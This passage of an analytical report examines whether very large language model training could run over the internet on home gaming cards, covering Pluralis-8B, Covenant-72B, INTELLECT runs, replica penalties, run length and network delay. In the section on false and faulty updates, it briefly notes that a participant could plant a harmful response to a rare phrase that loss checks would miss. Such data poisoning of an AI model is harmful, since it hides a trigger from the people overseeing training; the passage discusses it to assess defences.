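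The table shows how fast a gaming card with one layer could run before a 60-megabit upload link became the bottleneck (author's arithmetic). Percentages are shares of a peak speed of 1.6e14 FLOP/s.

| Width of layer | Parameters in layer | 32-bit signals | Signals 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 (Pluralis-8B) | 0.3 billion | 0.2% | 22% |
| 8,192 (Covenant-72B) | 0.8 billion | 0.3% | 35% |
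| 16,384 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 3.2 billion | 0.7% | 69% |

Wider layers help, but without compression the card would still be idle more than 99% of the time. With hundredfold compression, an ordinary upload link could support the 20% utilisation assumed in earlier calculations, not counting the traffic for averaging weights.

Card memory limits how far the square-cube law can help. A layer as wide as those in Llama 3.1 405B has about 52 GB of training state. It fits on a 24 GB card only if the optimizer values and the precise copy of the weights stay in the PC's ordinary memory, as they do in Agora. If the reference run trained a conventional model with 120 layers, each layer would have 17 billion parameters, and its weights and gradients alone would take 68 GB. Splitting such a layer between homes would bring back tensor parallelism and its constant exchanges of data. Developers could instead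 choose a model with many more, narrower layers, or a mixture of experts with the experts on different machines. Researchers have tried splitting up experts this way, but no one has shown that either option works over home connections at close to 2 trillion parameters.

### How Pluralis compresses the signals

The hundredfold compression depends on a restriction built into the model. In a language model of this type, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for every token. Pluralis restricts these outputs to about 51 shared directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. If every device knows the directions, each can send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120.

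Pluralis writes each output matrix as W = ZUᵀ, where U contains the 51 shared directions and training adjusts only the smaller matrix Z. Before sending a signal X, a machine subtracts the parts the receiver already has, such as fixed information about each token. It multiplies the remainder by U to get 51 numbers per token. The receiver multiplies these by Uᵀ and adds back the subtracted parts to recover X. The backward pass uses the same method. The compression loses no information, because the signals being compressed always lie within the shared directions.

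This compression restricts the model. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, whereas the unrestricted version would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues say that the restriction did no harm in their smaller tests. Their main comparison doesn't test whether it harmed Pluralis-8B, because the centralised reference run used the same compression. That run had a slightly lower loss than the internet run, which shows only the effect of unreliable machines and connections. There is also little evidence on how far the compression scales. Pluralis used 40 directions at a width of 2,048 and about 51 at a width of 5,120, and the company says that two configurations don't establish a scaling law.

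Agora also reduces the traffic for averaging weights. Machines that hold the same layers average 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. They average weights rather than gradients because weights change slowly, so slightly outdated values are acceptable and the exchange can run in the background. A machine may complete up to five more steps before the average arrives, so it adds the difference between the average and its earlier weights to its current weights instead of overwriting them.

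A typical home connection might be too slow. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a contributor needs 113 to 186 megabits per second in each direction, depending on the precision of the averaged weights. Signals between stages use about 40 megabits per second of this, and bursts of averaging use the rest. Spreading each burst over the 150 seconds that Agora allows would reduce the total to about 50 megabits per second (author's arithmetic), just below a 60-megabit upload limit. But exchanges failed more often at 50 and 100 megabits per second in Pluralis's simulations, so Pluralis required contributors to have a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

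Most contributors far exceeded the minimum. Their median download speed was 703 megabits per second, and the median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, which suggests that many of the machines were rented servers rather than gaming PCs. The run is good evidence that consumer graphics cards can train a model together over fast internet links, but weaker evidence that they could do so over ordinary home connections.

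Above the minimum speed, delay and the type of graphics card affected throughput more than bandwidth did. Every extra pipeline stage adds a round trip over the internet. Agora hides the delay by keeping many sequences in the pipeline at once, but with hundreds of stages, the delay would still limit how quickly each update could finish.

### The price of many replicas

The model gets worse for the same amount of computation as more replicas train separately. Charles and colleagues measured this effect with up to eight replicas and 30 local steps. The percentages are increases in loss relative to conventional training.

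| Model size | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Making up a small difference in loss can take a lot more compute. Epoch AI infers from this study that developers would need 1.5 times as much compute to get the same result with eight replicas as with one. If every further eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, then 10,000 replicas need about six times the compute of centralised training.

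A home-based version of the reference run could well have thousands of replicas. Of the 5.4 million gaming cards calculated earlier, 1.8 million would be working at any moment. At about 1,400 cards per replica, that makes about 1,300 replicas, for which Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of four. But the extra cards needed to compensate would form more replicas, and the factor would settle at nearly six. The run would then need around 30 million RTX 4090-class cards, at least ten times as many as there seem to be. With average cards, it would need more than the world's estimated 150 million gaming PCs (author's arithmetic).

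This extrapolation, which Epoch AI calls naive, goes to 10,000 replicas, 1,250 times the largest number that Charles and colleagues tested. Their results suggest that it may be too pessimistic for large models, since the penalty shrinks as models grow. At 2.4 billion parameters, the 1.1% difference corresponds to about 1.26 times the compute, judging by how quickly the loss fell between the two largest models in the study. Repeating that factor instead gives a little less than three times the compute for 10,000 replicas (author's arithmetic).

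Other results suggest that the penalty may grow faster than Epoch AI assumes. Sarfi and colleagues trained 512-million-parameter models with 50 local steps. DiLoCo's loss was 2.81 with 8 replicas, 2.87 with 16 and 2.93 with 32, compared with 2.69 for conventional training. Quadrupling the number of replicas therefore doubled the gap. The best SparseLoCo settings gave lower losses of 2.78, 2.80 and 2.88, but these also rose as replicas were added.

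Avraham and colleagues had the same problem with far fewer replicas. The last stage of Agora's pipeline had 16 machines and limited the speed of the whole run. They did not add more because they expected the slower learning to outweigh the extra speed. Between exchanges, the replicas drifted apart slightly more than the average model moved, which suggests that the replicas should have exchanged weights more often. If such limits also apply to larger models, a pool of millions of home machines could process many tokens without learning efficiently from them. More bandwidth would help by allowing more frequent exchanges, but home connections have little to spare.

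### Uneven speeds

Agora avoids much of the waiting for slow machines because it sends sequences one at a time to whichever machines are available, and sends more to faster ones. Coordinating programs called trainers choose the route and relay signals between stages. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others.

This flexibility requires spare capacity. The pipeline can move only as fast as its slowest stage, so Pluralis put more machines than necessary on the stages open to the public. Those machines ran at about 20% of their peak speed, compared with 36 to 39% on the stages Pluralis ran itself. The run also needed 745 active trainers to keep the pipeline full, because each handled only one sequence at a time.

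### Machines that come and go

Home machines also leave without warning. To make them easy to replace, Agora doesn't require a machine to keep any intermediate results after the forward pass. The trainer stores the signals, and the machine repeats the forward pass when the backward pass begins. This adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, which is a third more arithmetic.

Joining takes much longer than leaving. A new contributor first downloads a saved copy of its layers, which is usually out of date by the time it arrives. For the next 400 steps, the machine only receives averaged weights. For another 100 steps, it processes data to warm up its optimizer, but the system doesn't count that work towards the batch or include the machine's weights in the average. At about 50 seconds per step, these 500 steps take nearly seven hours.

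A PC that joined for eight hours every night would therefore contribute for about one hour. Agora's contributors stayed for an average of around three days at a time (author's arithmetic, from 669 arrivals and about 60 places). Sending each newcomer an up-to-date copy directly would shorten the wait but put a heavy load on the machines that supply the copies. Pluralis does this for its own machines. Until someone solves this problem, it is much too generous to assume that a PC lent for eight hours provides eight hours of training.

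Departures during an exchange cause less trouble. If a contributor disappears, Pluralis's servers average the values that did arrive. In Pluralis's tests, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in an exchange. Contributors don't calculate the averages themselves, because if one left partway through, every machine would miss part of the result. The public run therefore still depended on a core of reliable machines.

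### False and faulty updates

A participant might send a bad update because of a hardware fault, to sabotage the model, or to collect a reward without doing the work. In *Covenant-72B*, a validator applies a sample of the submitted updates to the model and checks whether they reduce the loss on a small amount of text. It also compares the improvement on a participant's assigned data with that on other data. If an update helps more on the other data, the participant probably copied it or ignored the assignment, and receives a negative score. The system also rescales unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average.

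This screening wastes some work. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the system used only 16.9, so nearly a third had no effect on the model. Not all of the rejected updates were bad, because the system deliberately kept spare participants to replace those who left. A test of overall loss would probably also miss an update that improves the model in general but plants a harmful response to one rare phrase.

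The same test is harder to use when each participant holds only a few layers, because measuring the loss requires the rest of the model. Agora relies mainly on controlling which machines can join. A central service checks that each machine runs unmodified software and issues a credential that expires unless the service renews it. Machines also shut themselves down if they detect invalid gradients or repeatedly miss exchanges. These measures catch many accidental faults, but a skilled attacker who controls the PC might bypass the software check. Repeating some of the work on a second machine and comparing the results would be a stronger safeguard, but checking everything this way would double the computation.

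## What training runs over the internet have achieved

Several groups have trained complete language models over the internet. They call this "decentralised" training whether it runs on gaming PCs or rented data-centre servers, and most of the computing so far has come from servers.

### From volunteers to rented H100s

Some early attempts relied on volunteers. In 2021, researchers used a system called DeDLOC to train a Bengali language model with 40 participants, some using their own graphics cards and others using free cloud services. They wanted to help people working in languages and fields that had no good pretrained models. *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2021) describes a single run to which volunteers could contribute desktops, laptops, servers and even Google's cloud AI chips, so the volunteered hardware could include data-centre machines.

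INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect finished in late 2024, was far larger and ran on data-centre processors. At its peak it used 112 H100s, in 14 groups of eight. *Is this the future of AI?*, in Tom's Guide, reported that people could at first contribute only by renting H100s through Prime Intellect's platform, for about $20 an hour. The company hoped to accept people's own hardware later.

Each group trained alone for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates, which took 7 minutes according to Epoch AI and 8.3 minutes according to *Covenant-72B*. If the exchange took 8.3 minutes, the processors were computing 82% of the time.

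The resulting model was about as good as expected for its modest compute. Epoch AI estimates that the model would score around 98 on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. That is close to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute.

Nous Research, another start-up, followed with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. The version that the Covenant team tested had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 2.9e23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Its training method is a form of data parallelism, so each participant had to hold several hundred gigabytes of training state. The participants almost certainly used data-centre hardware (author's inference).

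### Covenant-72B: the largest model, on data-centre processors

In March 2026, Covenant AI published a 72-billion-parameter model, the largest anyone had pretrained over the internet at the time. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8e23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the reference run.

Anyone could join the run without prior approval, unlike INTELLECT-1, and a blockchain-based system rewarded participants whose updates improved the model. But each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, which requires a data-centre server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with a maximum of 20 in any one round.

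The team had planned to lower the learning rate on a fixed schedule. Too few participants joined to reach the token target in time, so the team held the rate steady for 13,500 steps before lowering it further. Late in the run the loss stopped improving, and the team made it fall again by reducing the weight given to each combined update.

The Covenant team tested its model alongside earlier internet-trained models and several that companies or research groups had trained in data centres. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the seven tests. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and MMLU consists of exam questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The author calculated the FLOP figures using the 6ND rule.

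| Model | Where it trained | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 6.0e22 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 8.4e22 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Consilience (40B) | Internet | 2.9e23 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8e23 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 (65B) | Data centre | 5.5e23 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 8.4e23 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

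Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the compute. However, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at selecting training text. Covenant AI also ended the training run with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics, which probably helped on exam questions. The team acknowledges that the comparison isn't controlled. Measuring the effect of training over the internet would require training the same model on the same data in a data centre.

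The chat version's results are more uneven. Of the four chat models tested, it scored highest on following instructions and on competition mathematics. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks it got 55%, compared with 63% for LLaMA-2-70B's chat version and 70% for K2's.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests, and on MMLU it did no better than guessing. The two models differed in both training data and optimizer, so it is unclear which caused the lower scores.

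Covenant AI's processors were in their training phase 94.5% of the time. This figure is high because the exchanges were short, and it doesn't measure how much of the chips' speed was used. In each round, a participant spent 20 minutes on 30 steps of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, and the exchange took another 70 seconds. This comes to about 4e15 FLOP/s per participant, or 22% of the peak speed of eight B200s, if each can do 2.25e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Some participants may have finished early and waited for the 20 minutes to end.

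With all 20 places filled, the run would therefore have achieved about 8e16 FLOP/s (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI credits Templar, the network behind the run, with an effective 9e17 FLOP/s, 11 times as much. The higher figure is close to the combined peak speed of the participants' chips in 8-bit arithmetic, so it may not measure useful work. Based on the lower figure, the reference run needs about 700 times the pace of Covenant-72B, rather than the 64 times calculated earlier from Epoch AI's figure for Templar.

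### Pluralis-8B: the best test of consumer cards

Pluralis designed its Agora run to avoid relying on data-centre processors. It barred the most powerful of them and split the 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages. Training lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and covered 500 billion tokens.

Avraham and colleagues report that the run used a measured 3.08e22 FLOP, slightly more than the 2.6e22 given by the 6ND rule. On either figure, the run was smaller than INTELLECT-1. The reference run is 16,000 to 19,000 times as large as this run.

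The 330 contributed machines belonged to 176 operators. About 55% of the machines had an RTX 4090 or 5090, Nvidia's top gaming cards. Another 23% had workstation cards, which use similar chips but have more memory and cost several times as much. The remaining 22% had an L40S, a data-centre card that Pluralis admitted because it is closely related to one of the workstation models.

The two gaming models' share of the machines connected at any one time fell from about half in late May to 40% by late June, when the L40S was the most common card. The entry requirements probably kept many ordinary gamers out, since each machine needed at least 80 GB of main memory and gaming PCs typically have 16 to 32 GB.

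Pluralis's run had room for 60 contributors at once and filled up within two days of opening. Contributors came and went throughout, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures, but throughput held at about 170,000 tokens per second apart from two brief drops. One drop followed the loss of many machines from a single stage, and the other happened when too few of the coordinating programs were running to keep the pipeline supplied.

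#### What Pluralis supplied

Contributors only ever ran part of the model. Pluralis ran the first 5,000 of the 60,000 training steps entirely on its own machines. After that, it alone ran the first stage, on 8 machines, and the last stage, on 16. It also ran 4 machines in each of the five middle stages, for a total of 44 alongside as many as 60 from contributors.

Pluralis's share of the computing power was larger than its share of the machines. Avraham and colleagues list a peak speed of about 4.0e16 FLOP/s for the whole pool, equivalent to 40 H100s. The machines in the first and last stages averaged 5e14 FLOP/s each, which matches the rated speed of Nvidia's newest workstation card. If Pluralis used the same card in the middle stages, it provided about 56% of the pool's peak speed. The contributors' machines would then have provided the equivalent of about 18 H100s and done between a third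 and two-fifths of the computation (author's calculation).

The technical result is still interesting, because even the company's machines had no data-centre network connecting them to the contributors. But the training run was a joint effort between the company and its volunteers, and the volunteers contributed roughly as much computing power as two or three ordinary AI servers could provide.

#### How well it worked

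Agora's 63% efficiency is measured against an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B run on H100s. That run used only about a third of its chips' peak speed (author's arithmetic), and a well-tuned cluster can do better.

The machines' speed depended surprisingly little on how fast their cards were. Those with an L40S completed an average of 108 small batches a minute, compared with 95 for those with the newest workstation cards, whose peak speed is about 40% higher. The L40S machines tended to have the shortest network delays, and half of the machines with delays under 20 milliseconds had that card. Machines with delays of 60 to 80 milliseconds completed about 40% fewer batches than those in the fastest group, but most of them also had consumer cards, so it's unclear how much of the gap was due to distance and how much to hardware.

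The training loss fell to 2.41. Pluralis's centralised comparison run ended after 27,000 steps, so more than half of the internet run, including the final result, has no comparison. The loss recovered without intervention after a large group of contributors left at once around step 40,000.

Pluralis also ended its run early, after completing less than 40% of a learning-rate schedule that spanned 154,900 steps, or about 1.3 trillion tokens. Models usually improve noticeably as the learning rate approaches zero, so completing the schedule would probably have produced a better model. Avraham and colleagues judge the run by its loss and don't claim to have made a competitive model.

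The Agora run processed 170,000 tokens per second, which amounts to about 8.8e15 FLOP/s of useful work. The reference run needs 6,600 times that rate. At the same efficiency, that would take about 650,000 similar machines running continuously (author's arithmetic). Those machines would also have to train a model more than 200 times as large together, and the Agora run did not test training at that scale.

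### Crowd-v1: a model small enough for one PC

Hobby projects are at the other end of the scale. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* (2026) offers a language model with 658 million parameters for volunteers to train together. The project released it with random weights, so it could not yet produce coherent text and there was no training result to assess. Each participant starts from an identical copy and can check it against a published code.

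A model of this size avoids most of the difficulties described so far. Its training state takes up about 10.5 GB, which fits on many gaming cards. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5e19 FLOP, which a single RTX 4090 at 40% utilisation could complete in nine days (author's arithmetic). The project therefore doesn't need a crowd of devices, though one might finish sooner.

### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

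All the runs above were pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 instead used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a finished 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. More than 800 machines contributed to the run.

For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Generating the attempts is easy to spread across many machines because each attempt is independent. These machines only run the model, so they don't need gradients or optimizer values, which cuts the memory required for this model from 512 GB to 64 GB.

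Reinforcement learning also suits home connections, which usually download faster than they upload, because most of its traffic is downloads. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 KB and uploads almost instantly. Downloading 64 GB of new weights takes about 19 minutes at a typical home speed of 55 MB per second (author's arithmetic). Conventional training would have to wait for this download, but in reinforcement learning, machines can keep generating attempts in the meantime with weights that are two to five steps out of date, according to Epoch AI.

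Generation takes fewer FLOP per token than training but more processor time, because a machine writing one token at a time has to read the weights from memory repeatedly. INTELLECT-2 increased generation's share of the work further by discarding every group of attempts that all got the same score. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average and the model has nothing to learn from them. The machines therefore had to generate many more attempts than the developer used, which is partly why generation accounted for 80% of the compute.

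The other 20% still needs a conventional cluster or one of the methods described earlier. Reinforcement learning also has to start from a capable model, in this case one that Alibaba had already pretrained. Distributing reinforcement learning can therefore move part of a frontier model's training out of the data centre, but not the pretraining.

The advantage also shrinks as models grow. The weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model take up 4 TB in 16-bit form. Downloading them at 55 MB per second would take 20 hours, and no gaming PC could hold them in memory. Several machines could split one copy between them, as Prime Intellect has done with a pipeline that generated training data in its SYNTHETIC-2 project, but they would then have to exchange signals for every token they generate. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, centrally.

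### Can the growth continue?

Epoch AI found that internet training has grown 20-fold a year, a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. If it grew at that rate again, starting from Covenant-72B, someone would complete a run as large as the reference run in the summer of 2028 (author's arithmetic, like the other projections here).

Part of that growth reflects how small the first projects were. They used about 1e18 FLOP, 600,000 times less than the largest runs of 2025 and an amount one RTX 4090 could do in an afternoon. Moving from that scale to a hundred data-centre processors was a huge increase, which projects already using a hundred processors cannot repeat.

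More recent growth looks slower. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, training compute rose eightfold in about 15 months. That is roughly fivefold a year, the same as Epoch AI's rate for frontier models. At that pace, internet training would reach 5e26 FLOP in mid-2030 but would get no closer to the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, and one well-funded project could raise the growth rate.

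The number of processors grew little between those two runs. INTELLECT-1 had up to 112, and Covenant-72B would have had 160 if each of its 20 contributors ran eight. Most of the increase in computing power must have come from newer chips and from running them longer or more efficiently. Sustaining 20-fold annual growth would require far more participants.

The two networks that Epoch AI uses as a guide to future growth differ enormously in size. Folding@home peaked at 2.43e18 FLOP/s, enough for about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days, which is a twenty-fourth of the reference run. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy an AI site capable of a 3e27 FLOP run, six times the size of the reference run. Bitcoin is a weak guide to *idle* devices, though, because its miners bought most of that equipment to make money from it.

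From these two cases, Epoch AI infers that internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 and that the current fast growth could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent. At 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8, so a trend continuing from the end of 2025 would reach its limit between spring 2027 and autumn 2028. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach about 1e29 FLOP by autumn 2028, some 30 times the Bitcoin-based limit.

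The trend is also weak evidence about household hardware, because its largest recent runs used data-centre processors. There are only a few data points for consumer cards. Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers before the 8.6-billion-parameter one, so its models have barely grown.

The table lists the runs by date. FLOP figures follow the 6ND rule, and the last column shows how many times larger the reference run is.

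| Run | Date | Hardware | FLOP | Reference run is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeDLOC's Bengali model | 2021 | Volunteers' graphics cards and free cloud services | Not estimated | – |
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | Data centre: up to 112 rented H100s | 6e22 | 8,300 times |
| INTELLECT-2 (reinforcement learning) | 2025 | More than 800 machines; each copy of the model needed several gaming cards or a data-centre processor | Not estimated | – |
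| Consilience | 2025 | Almost certainly data centre | 2.9e23 | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B | Published March 2026 | Data centre: at least eight B200s per participant | 4.8e23 | 1,050 times |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | Gaming and workstation cards, some data-centre cards; probably over half the capacity from Pluralis | 2.6e22 | 19,000 times |
| Crowd-v1 | Released 2026, untrained | Volunteers' own machines | 5e19, if trained on 20 tokens per parameter | 10 million times |

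## Whether a longer run can make up for weaker hardware

A pool that is half as fast can finish the same run in twice the time, so even a small one would complete 5e26 FLOP eventually. At the speeds that real networks have reached, it would take (author's arithmetic):

- about 1,800 years at the 8.8e15 FLOP/s of the Pluralis-8B run
- 18 years at the 9e17 FLOP/s that Epoch AI reports for Covenant AI's network, or about 200 years at the 8e16 FLOP/s that the Covenant-72B run seems to have achieved
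- 6.5 years at Folding@home's peak of 2.43e18 FLOP/s, if a network built for protein simulation could train a language model equally fast

A group of volunteers patient enough for a run of six or even 18 years would almost certainly finish sooner by waiting a while before starting, because chips and training methods improve so quickly.

### Why a run can last too long

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who must finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time, but starting later gives it better chips and algorithms and usually a bigger budget.

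Suppose these advantages together grow at a continuous rate g, and the run lasts for a time L. Delaying the start by a short time δ makes the run faster by a fraction gδ but costs it a fraction δ/L of its duration. The delay is worthwhile whenever g is greater than 1/L, which means whenever the run is longer than 1/g. The best length is therefore

L = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + algorithm growth + spending growth)

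Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI currently puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year and growth in training costs at 3.5-fold. For algorithms, a threefold yearly gain is a common estimate. This gives

L = 1 ÷ (0.40 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.36 years, or 4.4 months

Varying the hardware rate across Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval, 1.36 to 1.66, changes the answer only from 4.5 to 4.2 months (author's arithmetic).

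Suppose two developers both have to finish in a year. One starts at once and trains for 12 months. The other waits 7.6 months, when each day of training is 5.7 times as effective by the same formula, and trains for the remaining 4.4 months. The late starter gets about twice as much effective compute (author's arithmetic).

Real developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compared the theory with 95 past runs and found that the average run used chips that were 2.5 years old. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict to plan around. Still, the longest run in the data lasted only six months. Sevilla replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantage of releasing late, but he still expected a limit of around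 a year to hold. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

### How long an idle pool should train

The 4.4-month figure assumes that a developer buys all the hardware at the start. A developer who can add chips partway through doesn't need to wait for a bigger budget, so Epoch AI left spending out of its 2025 update and got 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a formula for a developer who keeps buying chips during the run but can't change the training method. With the latest growth rates, the formula gives about six months (author's arithmetic).

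A pool of borrowed devices is different again, because its organiser doesn't buy the hardware. Owners replace their PCs when they like, and a new card can join a run already under way. If the pool's total speed stays constant, the only reason to delay is to get better algorithms, and the best run length is 1 ÷ 1.10 years, or about 11 months. A fast-growing pool should train for less time, since most of its computing power arrives late. If it grows 20-fold a year, the best length would be about five months (author's arithmetic).

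| Pool | Speed (FLOP/s) | Compute in 4.4 months | Compute in 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B run | 8.8e15 | 1e23 | 2.5e23 |
| Covenant-72B run, estimated from its reported steps | 8e16 | 9e23 | 2.3e24 |
| Covenant AI's network, Epoch AI's figure | 9e17 | 1e25 | 2.6e25 |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43e18 | 2.8e25 | 7e25 |

None of these pools gets close to 5e26 FLOP. The two largest could pass the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, and in 11 months both could exceed GPT-4's estimated compute.

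Extra time helps more when the pool is already large. Stretching the reference run from 100 days to 11 months cuts the number of RTX 4090-class cards it needs from 5.4 million to 1.6 million, at eight hours a day and 20% utilisation. Fewer cards also form fewer replicas, so less extra compute is needed to offset the quality lost when many replicas train separately. When that loss is included, using Epoch AI's rule, the number of cards needed drops from about 30 million to 7 million (author's arithmetic). That is still more than twice the number of such cards that probably exist.

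Slower progress would allow longer runs. Halving all the growth rates would double the best run length. If algorithms improved only 1.6-fold a year, the lowest estimate discussed below, a constant pool could usefully train for about two years. A pool's organiser can also adopt some improvements during a run. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* points out that developers save their runs regularly and can resume them with a better learning method. Changing the optimizer or the training text is fairly easy, but changing the model's structure often means training much of it again.

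A hobby group with no competitors faces the same trade-off if it wants to reach a certain level as early as possible, because a run that would take longer than 1/g finishes sooner if it starts later. The limit doesn't apply only if the group doesn't care when it finishes, or if waiting no longer brings better methods.

### Why more devices eventually stop helping

Adding devices to a pool can shorten a training run only up to a point, because training steps have to run one after another. Extra devices can process a bigger batch in each step, so the run needs fewer steps, but beyond a certain size, bigger batches stop reducing the number of steps.

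The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. Averaging over more text makes the estimate more accurate, but once it is accurate enough, further text adds little. The batch size at which this begins to matter is called the critical batch size. A widely used model, published by Sam McCandlish and colleagues in 2018, relates the batch size B to the steps and tokens needed to reach a given loss:

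steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch ÷ B)

tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + B ÷ critical batch)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. Making the batch four times larger cuts the steps by 37.5% but multiplies the tokens, and therefore the compute, by 2.5. Even an infinite batch could only halve the steps. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies the same model to reinforcement learning, so such training has a limit too.

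The model is less reliable for small batches. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, notes that the model predicts the smallest possible batch will be the most efficient, but in practice runs with AdamW, a common version of Adam, do best with a batch that grows with the amount of training text.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit directly. They took copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest that didn't noticeably raise the loss. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The two models gave similar results. By starting with small batches and doubling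 the batch size twice, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer steps.

For larger runs, researchers have to extrapolate. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, 2024) trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training text, not on model size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (*Power Lines*, 2025) reached the same conclusion. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch of about 27 million tokens. Schaipp's formula for the *best* batch gives 19 million, and the other formulas he lists range from about 14 million to 99 million (author's arithmetic, assuming 4,096-token sequences for the lowest). The batch of 63 million tokens used so far for DeepSeek-V3 and the reference run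 is well inside that range, but it may already be on the high side.

Better optimizers could raise the limit on batch size. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model trained with the Muon optimizer reached a lower loss than one trained with AdamW, despite using batches twice as large. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality with batches of up to 2 million tokens in a run of only 10.4 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical size of about 0.9 million tokens for a run of that length. A two- or threefold increase would help, but it wouldn't let a pool use millions of extra devices in place of months of training.

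### The delay in a long line of gaming cards

A training run needs a minimum number of steps, so the time per step limits how short the run can be. On home connections, network delay takes up much of each step.

A 671-billion-parameter model could be spread over 447 gaming cards with 24 GB each, arranged in a line with a 50-millisecond delay between neighbours. A signal would need about 22 seconds to travel forward through the line and another 22 to come back, so each update would take about 45 seconds before counting any arithmetic. Over 235,000 updates, the delays alone would add up to four months. More cards could form more lines, each processing part of the batch, but this would not reduce the delay along each line.

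The table shows the effect of adding lines, assuming the cards run at 20% utilisation and each line empties before every update (author's arithmetic).

| Cards working at once | Arithmetic | Network delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,470 (10 lines) | 8.7 months | 4 months | 12.7 months |
| 44,700 (100 lines) | 0.9 months | 4 months | 4.9 months |
| 447,000 (1,000 lines) | 0.1 months | 4 months | 4.1 months |

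The first tenfold increase in cards saves almost eight months and the second saves less than one.

The reference run is much harder because its training state would fill a line of about 1,370 cards. Each update would take 137 seconds, so 650,000 updates would take 2.8 years, far longer than the 100-day target or the 11 months that a constant pool could usefully train. The earlier estimates of 5.4 million and 30 million cards did not include this delay. If each PC keeps the optimizer values and the precise copy of the weights in its ordinary memory, the line shrinks to about 340 cards and the total delay to 8.4 months (author's arithmetic). That would fit within the 11 months, but for the same number of cards, shorter lines mean more replicas and so a greater loss of quality.

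Engineers have other ways to reduce the delay. If neighbouring cards were in the same region, 10 milliseconds apart, the 671-billion-parameter run would spend 24 days on delays instead of four months. Engineers could also shorten the line by placing the experts of a mixture-of-experts model side by side. That may be necessary anyway, since a line of 447 cards assumes a model that divides into 447 successive pieces, and most models have far fewer layers. A more radical option is to keep the line full and accept gradients from slightly outdated weights. This removes most of the waiting, but the gradients become less useful as the line gets longer. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo don't help, because the delay is inside each replica.

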